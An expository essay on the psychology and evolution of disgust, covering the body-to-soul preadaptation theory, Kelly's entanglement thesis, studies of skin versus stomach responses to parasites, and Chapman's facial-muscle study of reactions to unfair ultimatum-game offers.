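# From Spoiled Food to Broken Rules: Disgust as a Case of a Repurposed Drive

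## What disgust is and what it means to repurpose a drive

Disgust is the revulsion people feel at things such as faeces, vomit, maggots and rotting meat, together with the urge to get away from them. Most researchers regard it as a defence that keeps people from swallowing or touching what could poison or infect them. But people also report disgust at things that could not poison or infect them. English speakers call sour milk disgusting, and they say the same of an official who embezzles from a hospital. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Jonathan Haidt note in *On The Expansion Of Disgust* that people also make the disgust face at a wide range of moral wrongs.

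A common explanation is that humans repurposed an old drive. A system that evolved to keep bad food out of the mouth came to keep bad people at a distance. This explanation could be true in several ways. It could also be false, since people may have started calling embezzlers disgusting without feeling disgust toward them. "Moral disgust" is the usual name for whatever people report or show when someone breaks a norm, whether that is disgust or anger that they call disgust.

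### The disgust response

Disgust is most recognisable in the face. Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997), in *Body, Psyche, and Culture*, describe a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and sometimes a gaping mouth, along with nausea and, in extreme cases, vomiting. They take this as the mark of a system that guards the mouth, because nausea discourages eating and vomiting gets rid of what a person has already swallowed by mistake. Smaller movements fit this account too. In *Why do people vary in disgust?*, Tybur, Çınar and colleagues (2018) point out that the tongue pushes out food that tastes disgusting and the lips close against something that smells disgusting. The eyes also narrow, which may protect them from infectious spray or may just sharpen vision.

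A disgusted person also withdraws. In his lecture slides *Disgust*, Rozin (2010) contrasts disgust, which slightly lowers arousal and makes people want to move away, with anger, which raises arousal and makes them want to strike. If disgust at a cheat is real disgust, it should make people avoid the cheat more than attack him.

Disgust is different from distaste, the reflex that makes babies and other mammals reject bitter liquids from birth. Distaste depends on flavour, while core disgust, the revulsion at faeces, rot and vermin, depends on what people believe a thing is or where it has been. Most Americans would refuse a fried cockroach without ever having tasted one. Haidt and colleagues give a simple test. If a vegetable you dislike touches the potato on your plate, you still eat the potato, but you probably would not if a cockroach had walked over it. Rozin and his collaborator April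 Fallon define disgust partly by this effect, saying that an offensive object spoils acceptable food by even brief contact. The tendency to treat things as spoiled by such contact, even when no trace remains, is called contamination sensitivity.

The elicitors (triggers) of core disgust are mostly animals, their parts and their waste. Plants rarely disgust anyone, although many are toxic. Haidt and colleagues think this makes sense if the danger is infection, because germs and parasites spread mainly through contact with animals, people and what they leave behind, whereas a poisonous leaf doesn't contaminate the food next to it.

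### Contact and resemblance

Contamination sensitivity is odd, and Rozin turned to Victorian anthropology to help explain it. James Frazer and others had described two "laws" of magical thinking in traditional societies: the law of contagion, that things that have touched continue to influence each other, and the law of similarity, that things that look alike share their nature. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986) tested whether educated Americans also think this way.

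To test contagion, the researchers dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach briefly into a drink, and people no longer wanted the drink. People also said they liked a laundered shirt less if someone they disliked had worn it. To test similarity, the researchers offered people good chocolate fudge in the shape of faeces, which they were reluctant to eat, and had people throw darts at pictures of faces, where their aim was worse if they liked the person shown. A later paper by the economist William Schulze and two co-authors, quoted in Improbable Research's *Understanding Stigma with a ‘Dogfood Sandwich’* (2013), reports that in this line of research the sterilised cockroach lowered the average rating of the juice by more than 100 points. The quotation does not give the length of the scale, so the figure is best read as a large drop.

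*Head versus heart*, a paper on how talk of money affects such reactions, reports that people in these studies often laugh at themselves or almost apologise. They are reluctant even though they know better, so the reluctance does not rest on a mistaken belief about germs.

*Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response* (2007) criticised the method behind the fudge result and showed 105 participants photographs of edible, inedible, disgusting and mixed objects, the last including chocolate shaped like faeces. Participants rated how disgusting each object was twice, once in general and once as something they might eat. Thinking of the objects as food substantially changed the ratings, as one would expect if the mouth is central to disgust.

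The most useful numbers on morals come from a later study of second-hand goods, which Rozin reports in his lecture. Some 450 to 500 students rated, on a scale of 0 to 100, a new sweater and a laundered one that a particular kind of person had worn. They rated an ordinary man's sweater 20 points lower than the new one, and an accident victim's 33 points lower. A murderer's sweater lost 57 points, almost as many as the 60 for someone with AIDS and the 61 for someone with tuberculosis, even though murder is not infectious. Used cars showed a similar pattern with smaller losses.

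Rozin distinguishes three ideas that may lie behind such reactions, so the reactions don't by themselves show that people treat wickedness as a germ. If people imagine a physical residue, washing the sweater should solve the problem. If they imagine something like a spiritual essence, washing does nothing, though contact with a good person might help. If the sweater merely reminds them of the murderer, changing how it looks should be enough. Most people, he reports, combine all three, in proportions that vary with the source. Some of those 57 points may therefore reflect only an unpleasant association. The spiritual kind of contagion also exists outside the laboratory. In surveys of more than 2,000 Americans in five metropolitan areas, *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* found that 13 per cent definitely refused to try recycled wastewater, 49 per cent were willing and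 the rest were unsure. For a minority, no treatment would make the water acceptable, even if it ended up purer than bottled water.

### From the mouth to the moral order

Rozin, Haidt and fellow psychologist Clark McCauley proposed the best-known account of how disgust came to cover so much. In a 2008 chapter, they call it the "body-to-soul preadaptation theory" and date it to 1993. GMO Pundit's *Why the delay?* (2013) reprints part of that chapter.

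The account starts with distaste, the rejection of bad flavours. Core disgust came next. People began to reject things for what they were and had touched, which protected the body from disease. Disgust then spread to poor hygiene, corpses, sex that a culture regards as deviant, and wounds or deformities that break the body's outer "envelope". Haidt and colleagues group these as reminders that humans are animals. A further extension covers contact with strangers and undesirable people, as in the sweater study. Moral disgust comes last, and Haidt and colleagues think it protects human dignity and the social order. When they asked Americans to list disgusting things, the answers included racism, brutality, hypocrisy, ambulance-chasing lawyers and people who abandon their elderly parents.

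Haidt and colleagues suggest that disgust spreads from one elicitor to the next because people understand new situations through patterns of bodily experience, such as "some food makes me nauseous" or "washing removes danger". The category grows by family resemblance, so each elicitor is like some of the others, but no single feature is common to all. Sex, like eating, raises worries about what enters the body, and a corpse smells like spoiled meat.

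Resemblance explains why the extension is easy. According to the theory, the extension happens because every society needs its members to reject certain acts and people, and core disgust is a rejection system that already works. Toilet training is the model case. Infants are not repelled by faeces and will even put them in their mouths, but adults teach them revulsion, and from then on the child avoids faeces without supervision. The 2008 chapter argues that cultures can teach revulsion at forbidden sex or bad hygiene in the same way.

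The step to moral offences is the least secure. Haidt and colleagues observe that people sickened by a politician do not vomit after the speech, and they consider whether the moral use is only a figure of speech. They answer that French, German, Japanese, Bengali and several other languages also have a word that covers both bodily and moral offences. The overlap is therefore not a quirk of English, but speakers of different languages could have arrived at the same metaphor independently. Rozin and Haidt have since conceded that English speakers may use "disgusting" loosely for anything bad. They tie moral disgust proper to violations of purity and sacredness, and they disagree with the evolutionary psychologist Joshua Tybur and his colleagues on this point.

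### Are people disgusted by being animals?

The animal-reminder stage, which has also drawn objections, rests on the idea that people in many cultures want to see themselves as different in kind from animals, even though they eat, excrete, mate, bleed and die as animals do. Cultures therefore prescribe properly human ways of doing these things, and lapses disgust people. Haidt and colleagues cite the Puritan minister Cotton Mather, who noticed a dog urinating while he was doing the same and resolved in his diary to let his spirit soar at such moments. They also point out that tears, which people regard as uniquely human, are the only body fluid Americans do not find disgusting. Following the anthropologist Ernest Becker, they suspect that a fear of death underlies this disgust, because if we are animals, we die like them.

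Critics replied that animals breathe too, yet breathing disgusts nobody. There is also no obvious evolutionary reason to avoid reminders of one's animal nature, since they don't harm survival or reproduction. Tybur's group moved corpses and blood back under disease avoidance. Rozin and Haidt conceded that infection risk mattered more than their early papers had acknowledged, but argued that it could not explain reactions such as disgust at a man taking out his glass eye. They added that such items correlated more with one another than with items about rotting food.

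In surveys of people in North America and India, which the British Psychological Society summarised, Dolichan Kollareth and James Russell of Boston College found that only unpleasant reminders of animal nature disgusted anyone. In *Even Unpleasant Reminders That You Are an Animal Need Not Disgust You* (2018), they tested whether the reminder itself contributes to the disgust even in those cases. In their first experiment, 200 Americans saw a person in danger or suffering, next to an animal in the same plight, with a sentence pointing out the parallel. On a scale from 0 to 7, the dangerous scenes produced fear (3.86) and hardly any disgust (0.29), while the scenes of suffering produced sadness (3.94) and little disgust (0.49).

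The second experiment used pictures more likely to disgust, such as a man vomiting or a decaying body. Half of the 400 participants saw only the human picture, and half also saw an animal doing the same. If reminders that humans are animals cause disgust, the second group should have felt more of it. Instead, their disgust averaged 2.81, compared with 3.57 for those who saw only the human. The animal pictures had strengthened the reminder only modestly (4.23 compared with 3.79 on a seven-point scale), but a weak manipulation would normally produce a small rise in disgust, not a fall. In a third experiment with another 400 people, the reminder again did not increase disgust.

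So the elicitors in this group are real, and they may well belong together, but the proposed reason for them looks wrong, which leaves a central gap in the theory. The risk of infection can explain disgust at corpses and open wounds, but it explains disgust at glass eyes less well.

### Adaptation, byproduct, exaptation

The "preadaptation" in the theory's name comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who argued in 1960 that evolutionary novelty arises mainly when an existing system is recruited to a new function, a process also called co-option. The word sounds as if evolution had prepared the system in advance, and the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed replacing it.

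Gould and Vrba reserve "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection built for its current role. A feature that evolved for another role, or for none, and now helps its bearer survive or reproduce is an exaptation. Their main example is feathers. They use a common account, without vouching for it, in which feathers first evolved as insulation, larger feathers on the arms then helped a running dinosaur catch insects, and flight came later. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, feathered, running ancestor of birds would show that feathers did not first evolve for flight. Palaeontologists have since found feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, as Live Science's *Exaptation* explains. Once feathers helped birds to fly, selection reshaped them for flying, and Gould and Vrba call such later changes secondary adaptations. A complex trait usually contains both exaptations and secondary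 adaptations.

An exaptation can also begin as a byproduct, a side effect that selection never favoured for itself. For example, the unfused skull bones of newborn mammals help the head through the birth canal. Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have the same gaps between their skull bones. This suggests that the gaps did not evolve to make birth easier.

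A trait's present usefulness does not reveal why it first evolved. Gould and Vrba give the example of female spotted hyenas, which have genitals that look like a male's and display them when greeting other members of the clan. A leading hyena researcher inferred that the organs had evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that they were a side effect of high levels of male hormones and were only later put to social use, which fits a 1979 study that found no difference in those hormones between the sexes. They did not claim to have proved this, but they objected that nobody had thought to check. Similarly, even if shunning cheats helps a group to cooperate, it does not follow that disgust evolved to make people shun them.

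Gould and Vrba were writing about biological fitness. Rozin and Haidt extend the idea to culture, where a practice can spread by teaching and imitation without any genetic change and without leading anyone to have more children. "Co-option" is the safer word for both the biological and cultural cases, as long as the writer specifies which one is meant.

### What a claim of repurposing has to answer

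Anyone who claims that a drive has a new use should explain its old one. Disgust may have originally protected against poison, infection or both. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that human disgust formed when separate defences against the two merged. The original function affects what we should expect to find later. A defence against poison would bring nausea and a concern with the mouth, while a defence against parasites would bring a concern with touch.

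The new connection may have come from genetic evolution, culture, or learning within one person's life. The late development of disgust in children is not enough to show which. Children do not show the full response, with contamination sensitivity, until about the age of five to seven. Haidt and colleagues also cite a review of some 50 cases of feral humans, none of whom showed any sign of disgust, and conclude that disgust is in large part a cultural product. Tybur and colleagues object that a trait missing at birth need not be learned, as teeth and beards show. They cite a study of female Finnish twins in which sensitivity to disease-related disgust correlated at 0.49 in identical pairs and 0.23 in fraternal pairs. Genes were estimated to account for half of the variation and the shared family environment for none.

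These findings are compatible, because genes could set the strength of a response whose targets are largely learned. The twin study measured how strongly people react to signs of infection and did not examine where anyone learned to find racism disgusting. The moral targets do vary. Haidt and colleagues found that students in Chicago mostly named cruelty and bigotry, while students in Hiroshima named everyday slights and their own failures.

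Finally, the parts of the disgust response (the facial expression, nausea, withdrawal, and a sense of contamination) need not occur together, so a repurposed version may keep only some of them. Researchers disagree about which ones a moral reaction must include to count as disgust. In his lecture, Rozin lists some of the positions: Edward Royzman requires nausea, others look to the facial expression, and Robin Nabi regards the moral use of the word as purely metaphorical. Most of what people call moral disgust would probably fail Royzman's test, though the reaction to the murderer's sweater could count if the test were a sense of contamination.

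## Poison rejection and parasite avoidance: were two defences merged into one?

Nausea protects people from eating harmful things, while contamination sensitivity makes them wary of anything a filthy thing has touched, even if they don't mean to eat it. Yet maggoty meat usually produces both reactions. Daniel Kelly thinks they come from separate defences, one against poison and one against parasites, which fused during human evolution. He calls this the entanglement thesis, and he defended it first in his doctoral dissertation, *Projectivism psychologized*, and then in his book *Yuck!* (2011).

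The thesis bears on moral disgust because Kelly also holds that the merged system later came to enforce social norms. If disgust is a single system, any new use of it should involve all its features, including nausea and a sense of contamination. If it is two loosely connected systems, a moral reaction could have taken over one without the other.

### The two mechanisms and why they might have merged

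The poison mechanism monitors what a person eats. Kelly writes in a blog post on the history of disgust that its task is to stop people from swallowing anything likely to cause the symptoms of food poisoning. It responds to signs of bad food and to particular foods that have made that person sick before. The response includes nausea, a quick recoil, and the open-mouthed grimace that Kelly calls the gape.

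The parasite mechanism has a wider function, which is to protect against infectious disease in general. It keeps people away from microbes that their immune systems would otherwise have to fight. It responds to things that tend to accompany infection, such as faeces, open sores, or a companion who is feverish and sneezing. It produces a lasting sense that the thing is offensive and a tendency to treat whatever that thing has touched as tainted.

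Kelly (2015) argues in *Disgust, Racism and the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that other animals have mechanisms with functions similar to poison rejection and parasite avoidance, but that the two have merged only in humans. He thinks disgust is uniquely human in this sense, although its components are old and widespread.

Kelly traces the merger to diet. Humans live in deserts, rainforests and tundra and eat what each place offers, so they often have to judge unfamiliar food. *Cultural and biological evolutionary perspectives on disgust*, discussing what Rozin called the omnivore's dilemma, points out that the best way to avoid infection would be never to put anything in one's mouth, but people need calories. Meat made the problem worse. According to a review of *Yuck!* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly emphasizes that human ancestors added meat to their diet relatively recently.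 Species that feed on carrion seem to have had time to evolve tougher digestive systems. Human ancestors had not had that time, but they already had two kinds of aversion that could combine to deal with a food that was also a source of infection.

Disgust combines a response from poison rejection with triggers from parasite avoidance. The response is much the same whatever sets it off, but the triggers are open-ended. Signs of infection differ from one habitat to the next, so people have to learn the local ones, partly from the disgusted faces of those around them.

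Kelly's thesis is appealing partly because it accommodates two rival accounts. Rozin treats disgust as centred on the mouth, while Valerie Curtis and others treat it as a "behavioural immune system", the human version of the disease avoidance found in other animals. On Kelly's view, each account describes one of the two defences that merged to form disgust.

If the thesis is right, disgust should also be somewhat clumsy, producing reactions that don't suit the danger. Kelly, in *Cast in a Bad Light or Reflected in a Dark Mirror?*, calls it a "kludge", an engineer's word for an inelegant solution put together from available parts. He argues that any trigger sets off the full set of reactions. People therefore feel nausea even when the danger is catching something from a sick person, and a sense of contamination even when the danger is a food that upsets the stomach but cannot spread, though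 neither reaction is needed in those cases.

### Evidence from newborns, rats and children

There is good evidence that the poison defence is old and can exist without parasite avoidance. *Disgust Talked About* (Strohminger, 2014) describes how newborns wrinkle their noses, squint, frown and stick out their tongues at bitter and sour flavours, and how other mammals do much the same. Spitting and head-shaking help clear the substance from the mouth and face. Babies reject these flavours years before they show any sense of contamination.

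The sour flavours complicate Kelly's account, however. Bitter receptors respond to plant toxins, but sour receptors respond to acids, which bacteria produce as they grow. This is why spoiled milk tastes sour. Strohminger concludes that distaste guards against microbes as well as poisons, and names Kelly among those who have overlooked this. If she is right, the "poison" defence was already partly a defence against infection before any merger, and the two starting points were less distinct than Kelly supposes. There could still have been plenty left to merge, because tasting acid is very different from noticing that a neighbour is ill.

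Animals can also learn to reject a food as poison after one bad experience. The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues showed this in the 1950s by letting rats drink sweetened water while exposing them to radiation, which makes rats ill. The rats afterwards avoided the sweet taste. In a later experiment, Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. They then made some rats ill and gave others an electric shock. The rats made ill later avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

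People learn in the same way. Someone who is sick after a meal can develop an intense aversion to the last thing they ate, even hours later. Psychologists call this the Garcia effect or "sauce béarnaise syndrome". Most learning by association requires the two events to be close together, so the long delay and the bias towards food suggest a mechanism specialised for linking illness to an earlier meal. But rats have it too, so it is evidence for one of Kelly's two ingredients and doesn't show whether the two later combined. Strohminger adds that nausea may create the aversion, with disgust only maintaining it afterwards.

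Contamination sensitivity develops much later. Strohminger dates the first signs of disgust to about the age of three, when children begin to refuse bugs they would happily have eaten a year earlier. The full response, including sensitivity to contamination, takes some years more to develop. We would expect such different timetables if the two mechanisms had different origins.

Other accounts would also explain them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that children may get better at reasoning about causes, and so apply one basic disgust response to more things. There would then be no separate parasite mechanism to merge. Strohminger links the delay to feeding: between weaning and about the seventh birthday, children learn which foods are acceptable, and early disgust would interfere with that learning. Reports of feral children do not help to choose between these explanations.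 Strohminger writes that such children do show disgust, contrary to the review that Haidt and colleagues cite, but the reports are too poor to be strong evidence either way.

Kelly lists spoiled meat among the things that disgust people innately. This claim is harder to test, but a blog post by Traditions of Conflict, *The limits of the proposed 'behavioral immune system'*, collects reports of peoples who ate spoiled meat regularly. A missionary among the Warao of South America described them eating rotten fish and meat without the slightest scruple. The Yaghan of Tierra del Fuego feasted on putrid beached whales, and stomach trouble from spoiled meat was reportedly common among them. Outsiders wrote such accounts, often with some contempt, and hungry people may eat what disgusts them. The reports support Kelly's view that bad meat was dangerous, but they also suggest that the aversion to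 it is weaker, or easier to unlearn, than his list implies.

Not everyone accepts that the combination is unique to humans, either. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* describes disgust as a very old mammalian defence against disease. It reports a proposal that animals benefited from keeping their nests clean, because microbes thrive in moist excrement and an animal that swallows it can fall ill. If that is right, rejecting things by mouth and avoiding infection were connected long before any human ancestor began eating meat.

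### What entanglement amounts to

Most of this evidence concerns the two defences before they merged. The merger itself has much less direct support, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this problem is built into Kelly's argument. To show that there were two mechanisms, Kelly has to point to cases where one appears without the other, but every such case in humans is also a reason to doubt that the two have merged. The reviewer's example is that people wrinkle their faces at the thought of eating certain things, while their skin crawls at the thought of touching others. The two reactions often occur together but apparently need not. Kelly does not make clear whether both mechanisms must be active for a reaction to count as disgust.

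A defence that operates on its own in rats and babies could still be joined to another in adults, just as the separate bones of a newborn's skull later fuse.

A more serious difficulty is that the old rejection reflex can operate in adults without any sense of contamination. People who dislike a vegetable may grimace at its taste, for example, but they will still eat the potato it touched. Kelly could say that distaste survived as a separate reflex alongside the new emotion. That seems reasonable, but it means the emotion did not absorb the whole poison defence, and he would then need to explain which parts it did absorb.

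Kelly's claim that the two defences merged could mean at least two things. One is full fusion, in which disgust is a single system and anything that triggers it produces the whole response. The other is a shared response, in which people still detect bad food and infection separately, but either can bring on the nausea and the grimace. Kelly seems to mean full fusion, since he writes that the components occur together with lawlike regularity and that triggering disgust reliably activates all of them. The reviewer's impression, however, is that people react differently to disgusting tastes, sights and textures.

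### Fleas and infected wounds

Researchers have since studied the contrast between a wrinkled face and crawling skin in experiments. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2021), in *The skin crawls, the stomach turns*, start by observing that nausea does not protect against fleas. People pick up microbes by swallowing or touching something, whereas fleas, ticks and lice pursue a host and attach themselves to its skin, where they have to be scratched or picked off. Many animals groom to remove them, and when experimenters removed the parasites from Cape ground squirrels, the squirrels reproduced more successfully. Itching seems to be part of the same defence. *Discovery of an Adaptive Neuroimmune Response Driving Itch and Fast Tick Removal* reports that in hosts already sensitised to ticks, a bite causes local itching, which leads to the tick's removal before it can pass on many of the diseases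 it carries.

The researchers wanted to know whether humans also have a separate defence of the skin. In their first study, 395 Americans recruited online each watched four 90-second videos. Two showed signs of disease, such as rotten meat, dirty toilets, warts or an infected wound, and two showed fleas, bed bugs, ticks, mosquitoes or spiders. After each video, the participants rated how strongly they had felt sensations related to the stomach and throat, such as nausea and gagging, and to the skin, such as itching and an urge to scratch. The second study used a similar procedure with 318 Californian students. In the third, 361 people approached in public places in Shanghai watched one video of an infected wound and one of fleas.

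In both American studies, the disease videos produced more stomach sensations than skin sensations, and the parasite videos did the opposite. In Shanghai, the wound produced the stronger stomach response and the fleas produced the stronger skin response. The effect was substantial in all three samples (η² = 0.36, 0.58 and 0.22, where 0 means no effect). The online participants also reported scratching more during the parasite videos than during the disease videos, an average of 2.6 times compared with 2.06. The difference in Shanghai was slight (1.01 compared with 0.88).

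Warts and infected wounds mostly made people feel nauseated rather than making their skin crawl, even though they are on the skin. The skin response therefore seems specific to creatures that crawl and bite, rather than extending to every disease that spreads by touch.

But the two responses also overlapped strongly. People who reported more of one tended to report more of the other, with correlations of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.76 in the three studies. When the researchers looked for groups of sensations that rose and fell together, the first dimension accounted for 67 or 68 per cent of the variation and the second for only 6 to 10 per cent. Some of this overlap may be an artefact, since people who give high ratings to everything will produce such correlations whatever they feel. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that the two defences may share some basic machinery, or that they may be quite distinct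 but respond to the same videos. They add that people usually discover a parasite by feeling it, so a video may make the defences look more alike than they are.

The word "disgust" also helps make the two defences look like one. Among the online Americans, how "disgusted" people said they were by parasites depended on both their stomach and their skin sensations. In Shanghai, how strongly people said they felt the nearest Mandarin equivalent depended only on their stomach sensations.

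These results suggest that no single defence covers everything infectious, but they don't test Kelly's entanglement thesis, which is about microbes and poisons. The studies separate responses to microbes from responses to fleas, and none of the videos showed a poison that was not also a source of infection. Skin-crawling was a natural candidate for part of Kelly's parasite mechanism, but he could accept that the skin has its own defence, which was never part of the merger.

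He could even claim some support. The infected arm made people feel sick even though nobody was going to eat it, and a kludge would produce that kind of superfluous nausea. The contamination ratings fit his view less well. If nausea and contamination belong to one response, they should rise and fall together. In the first study, feeling contaminated, feeling unclean and wanting to wash were all more closely associated with nausea than with itching. Among the students and in Shanghai, however, the urge to wash was more closely associated with skin sensations, such as the urge to scratch. Kupfer and colleagues had expected a clearer result and suspect that videos are a weak way to make people feel contaminated, because that feeling comes mainly from physical contact.

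### The value of eating and the value of touching

In their book *Objection* (2018), Debra Lieberman and Carlton Patrick divide disgust by what a person might do with a thing, whereas Kelly divides it by the kind of danger the thing poses. They propose that the mind separately estimates the value of eating something, of touching it, and of having sex with someone. Disgust is the feeling that goes with a low estimate, and it steers the person away from that act.

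Signs of infection lower both estimates, but other information mainly affects one of them. Hunger makes a doubtful meal more acceptable, and affection does the same for contact with someone who might be ill. Someone cooking dinner will handle raw chicken without much fuss but would be revolted by the idea of eating it. A parent will wipe the nose of a child with a cold despite the obvious signs of infection.

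There is evidence that people weigh contact in this way. *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies* found that people everywhere were more willing to risk infectious contact with those they valued highly. Local conditions also affected this willingness, but specifically towards valued partners. So avoidance of infection takes account of what a person would lose by keeping away. The study was about contact, so it does not show that eating has a separate estimate. *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, the photograph study described earlier, comes closer to showing this, because participants' ratings changed when they thought of the same objects as food. Other researchers also accept the general division, and *The evolution of disgust for pathogen detection and avoidance* describes disgust as regulating both consumption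 and contact.

This account can explain why nausea and contamination so often occur together without supposing that two defences merged. Rotting meat is bad to eat and bad to touch, so its estimated value falls both as food and as something to touch. The account also explains why nausea and contamination sometimes occur separately. A disliked vegetable has a low value as food but an ordinary value as something to touch, so it doesn't contaminate the potato next to it.

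Lieberman and Patrick's proposal, if correct, would not refute every version of Kelly's thesis. It concerns the calculations that lead to disgust, while a shared response concerns what happens once those calculations indicate danger. Human ancestors could have kept separate estimates for eating and touching, with both coming to trigger the nausea and gape that began as a defence against poison. That would explain why people feel sick at an infected wound. Full fusion is much harder to reconcile with the evidence from vegetables, fleas and raw chicken, so a defender of entanglement would do better to abandon it and argue for the shared response.

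### What would decide the matter

A good test would need something that sets off the poison defence but carries no sign of infection, and the Garcia effect supplies it. Suppose someone ate béarnaise sauce, was sick that night from an unrelated cause such as a drug, and now cannot bear to eat the sauce. The test is whether that person would eat a potato that had touched it. If the person refuses the potato, even after someone has wiped off every trace of sauce, then learning that a food is poisonous also makes people treat it as contaminating, as full fusion requires. If the person refuses the sauce but eats the potato, the poison defence still works alone in adults.

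The opposite test would use a sign of infection unrelated to food, such as a fever in a stranger whose hand participants shake. Both versions of entanglement predict some nausea. To test how closely the nausea is tied to avoiding contamination, researchers could give half the participants a drug that suppresses nausea and see whether they become more willing to touch things the stranger has handled. If they do not, nausea and contamination avoidance have little in common beyond their triggers.

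Neither experiment would show whether humans are unique, because that would require studying other species. The most damaging result for Kelly would be finding an animal that gapes at good food because something infectious has touched it.

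## The disgust face at unfair offers

People raise the upper lip and wrinkle the nose at bitter drinks and rotting meat. If the same defence also responds to moral wrongs, people should make those movements when someone behaves badly in a way that involves no dirt, food or bodies. In 2009 the psychologist Hanah Chapman and three colleagues at the University of Toronto looked for the movements in people who had just been offered one dollar out of ten. They found the movements and concluded that moral disgust grew out of the rejection of bad tastes.

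The face people make at an unfair offer could match the face they make at a bitter drink for several reasons. The player might be having the original disgust response, with its nausea and urge to get away (a shared response). She might be making a face that everyone understands, as people do when they pinch their noses at a bad idea (a shared signal). Or the offer and the drink might have nothing in common except that both are unpleasant (shared unpleasantness). Only a shared response would mean that the drive itself has been repurposed.

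### Bitter drinks, photographs and a game about money

Chapman's team used electromyography to record the levator labii, the muscle that lifts the upper lip and wrinkles the nose. Electrodes on the skin pick up the muscle's electrical activity, even when it contracts too slightly for an observer to see.

In the first experiment, 27 people drank small samples of bitter, salty and sour liquids, along with water and a sweet drink about as strong as the unpleasant ones. The muscle was more active for the unpleasant drinks than for the sweet one. The sweet drink had no more effect than water, so a strong flavour alone does not activate it. The muscle contracted more when people rated a drink as more unpleasant.

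Next, 18 people looked at photographs of faeces, injuries, insects and similar things. The team also showed them sad photographs that were just as negative, to check whether any upsetting picture would have the same effect. The sad photographs produced no more muscle activity than neutral ones. Muscle activity rose with ratings of disgust (a correlation of 0.52) but hardly at all with ratings of sadness (0.19).

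The last experiment used the ultimatum game, which economists devised to study bargaining. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. People often turn down small shares, even though they would earn more by accepting any offer above zero. In the Toronto version, 16 participants played 20 rounds as the responder, with $10 at stake each time. Ten rounds were with human partners, who were working for the experimenters, and ten were with a computer, but a program chose every offer. The offers ranged from an even split to $9 for the proposer and $1 for the participant.

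Participants accepted every even split and rejected 73 per cent of the $9:$1 offers. After each round, they rated how well photographs of seven facial expressions matched their feelings. The team used pictures because English speakers often say "disgusting" when they mean "infuriating". As the offers got worse, ratings for the disgusted, angry and sad faces all rose, and the disgusted face was rated highest. The levator labii muscle was more active for $9:$1 offers than for even or $7:$3 splits. Its activity correlated with ratings of the disgusted face (0.61), but not reliably with ratings of the angry (0.14) or sad (0.05) face.

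The team recorded the same facial movement in response to bad tastes, pictures of contaminants and unfair offers. The movement helps keep harmful substances out of the nose and mouth, but an unfair offer involves nothing to keep out. The team took the response to unfairness to be a remnant of the older function, and suggested that the impulse to reject bad food had been co-opted for social life. Even if they are right, the experiment cannot show whether this happened through genes or culture, because adults who had learned as children to make this face at bad behaviour would produce the same recordings.

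The researchers ranked each participant's rounds by how disgusting the participant had found them, averaged the muscle activity at each rank across all 16 people, and correlated those averages. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the correlation of 0.61 exaggerates how well anyone could predict one person's face in one round. Mild unfairness didn't increase the muscle's activity, which was, if anything, slightly lower at $7:$3 offers than at even splits.

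Participants reacted to a computer's offers almost exactly as they did to a person's, so the team pooled the two. This is puzzling, because a computer can't cheat anyone. Perhaps people treat it as a social partner anyway. If they don't, the disgust face may simply be a reaction to getting one dollar after hoping for five, and have little to do with morality.

Rejecting an offer is not obviously a form of withdrawal either. Disgust ratings predicted rejection somewhat better than anger ratings (0.70 compared with 0.58), and Chapman's team suggested that people respond to unfair offers as they would to a plate of spoiled food. However, rejecting a $9:$1 offer also costs the proposer nine dollars. In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps the money whatever the responder does, and people reject less often. People therefore reject offers partly to punish the proposer, which sounds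 more like anger.

### A borrowed face, or an angry one

In 2011 the psychologists Edward Royzman and Robert Kurzban objected that people may put on a disgust face for others, since expressions depend heavily on who is watching. Someone who curls a lip at an unfair offer could be using the face as a metaphor, just as other people use the word "disgust". Royzman and Kurzban also criticized researchers for failing to separate ordinary disgust that an immoral act happens to cause from a distinct emotion of moral disgust.

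Chapman and her co-author Adam Anderson replied by defending disgust as a basic emotion with its own built-in facial pattern. Royzman and Kurzban characterised this view as treating facial movements like goosebumps, which nobody gets as a figure of speech, so a metaphor could not produce them. They answered that the evidence did not show this, and that the metaphor account fitted all the data at least as well.

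The design of the game slightly supports Chapman and Anderson's interpretation. A contraction too small to see is a poor signal, and people have little reason to make faces at a computer. But habits of expression persist without an audience, which is why people gesture while on the telephone. A faint, private version of a public signal would look much like what the electrodes recorded.

The face might also express anger. Piazza, Landy and colleagues, in *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition*, describe studies in which people took the standard wrinkled-nose face for anger, particularly when another detail in the picture, such as a raised fist, suggested a social offence. Chapman's team had anticipated this worry and asked separate observers to match faces with written labels. For labels such as "tasting something bad", the observers chose the disgusted face 85 per cent of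 the time and the angry face 4 per cent. But these observers had only labels to go on, whereas the players were judging their own feelings just after someone had treated them unfairly.

Darwin thought that extreme disgust involves the mouth movements that come before vomiting. A group led by the psychologist Sherri Widen used this idea to build a "sick face", with a dropped jaw, raised upper lip, raised cheeks and tight eyelids. Piazza and colleagues report that when another team asked observers to match faces to situations, they tended to choose the sick face for dirty toilets, spoiled milk and dead bodies. For bullying, stealing and unfairness, they chose the standard disgust face, and hardly anyone chose the sick one. The players in Toronto had no sick face among their seven options. They may have picked the standard disgust face because it is the usual face for disapproval, without feeling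 that they had tasted anything bad.

This undermines the ratings more than the muscle recordings, since both faces involve a raised upper lip. But the recordings are ambiguous too, because the Toronto electrodes sat over a region of the face involved in both raising the lip and wrinkling the nose. *Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors*, a systematic review by Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti (2025), cites a later tasting study of 18 people in which raising the lip was associated with distaste but wrinkling the nose was not. So it is possible that people wrinkle their noses at unfair offers but raise their upper lips at bitter drinks.

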